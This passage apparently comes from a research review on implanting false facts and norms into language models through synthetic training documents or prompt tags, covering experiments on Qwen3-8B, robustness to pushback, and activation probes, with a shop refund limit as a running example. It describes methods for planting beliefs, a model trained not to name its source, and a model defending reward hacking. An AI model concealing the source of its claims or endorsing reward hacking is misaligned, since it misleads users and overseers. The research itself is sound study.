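The researchers also tested what makes the documents effective. They started with poor documents that contradicted the intended story, mentioned the fact only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised them, pursuing one goal at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the story or more direct about the fact helped a great deal, while making them more realistic helped much less. Replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones made no difference.

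A difference in training data can explain why that last result seems to conflict with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that models learn more from reliable sources. Their model was trained on data in which one tag accompanied correct definitions and another accompanied wrong ones. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, every source made the same claims, so the data gave the model no basis for favoring one source over another. A shop should probably worry less about whether its articles look like real journalism than about whether one of them gives a conflicting limit, such as $250.

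### Facts placed in the prompt

Slocum and colleagues found that a model given a false fact only in its prompt often used the fact but abandoned it when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to remove this weakness through training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a tag that stated its fact. They then put a new fact in the tag and measured how often the model acted on it as its own knowledge. They counted a reply as a failure if it mentioned the tag as its source.

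On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the model came close to models trained on documents about the particular fact, except for events after its knowledge cutoff.

The difference appeared when a question assumed the truth or a user said that authoritative sources disagreed. In these cases, the model with the false claim in its prompt abandoned it more often than the models with the claim in their weights. Further reinforcement learning made the prompted model somewhat better at resisting users who pushed back, but not at resisting questions that assumed the truth. This training also rewarded the model for not naming its source, which is close to what the main score measures, so a higher score afterwards is weaker evidence of belief.

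Sutradhar and Roger also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's intermediate activations, using the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations into the words they make more likely. These words were about as rare for a false fact in the tag as for one that a model had learned from documents. But the two did not hold up equally well in argument, so an internal test of this kind can't replace challenging the model.

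Storing a fact in the weights by training on documents about it also made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model with facts in its prompt kept most of this ability.

### From facts to norms

Slocum and colleagues note that they tested isolated facts, not normative beliefs about what one should do. Some of their findings probably carry over. The oven code changed because the model already aimed to help its user bake a cake, so the documents only had to supply a temperature. Similarly, an assistant that already tries to follow its employer's rules may only need to learn that the limit is $200. Consistent, direct and varied articles should help it learn this fact, which is also easy to implant because nothing in pretraining contradicts it.

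A norm that opposes what the model already tends to do serves none of its existing goals, so the training text has to supply a motive as well as the norm. The approval of reward hacking that Llama defended in Jose and Stastny's debates would count as a robust belief by Slocum and colleagues' standard, but it did not prevent broader misalignment.

The truth probes transfer least well. A probe might show that the assistant represents "this shop's assistant refers refunds above $200 to a manager" as true, yet the assistant might still pay a $340 refund without referring it. The probe would have measured the assistant's belief about the shop's practice, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues would call internalization, but not its readiness to act on that belief.

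Robustness also means something different for a rule than for a fact. In the tests on facts, a model counts as less robust whenever it gives up the claim it was trained on. A good assistant should keep to the limit when a customer claims that the shop has abolished it, but drop the limit when the shop announces a new one in the system prompt. A test of a policy therefore needs both cases. An assistant that ignored both messages would look very robust on Slocum and colleagues' tests, but would keep applying the old limit after the shop had changed it.
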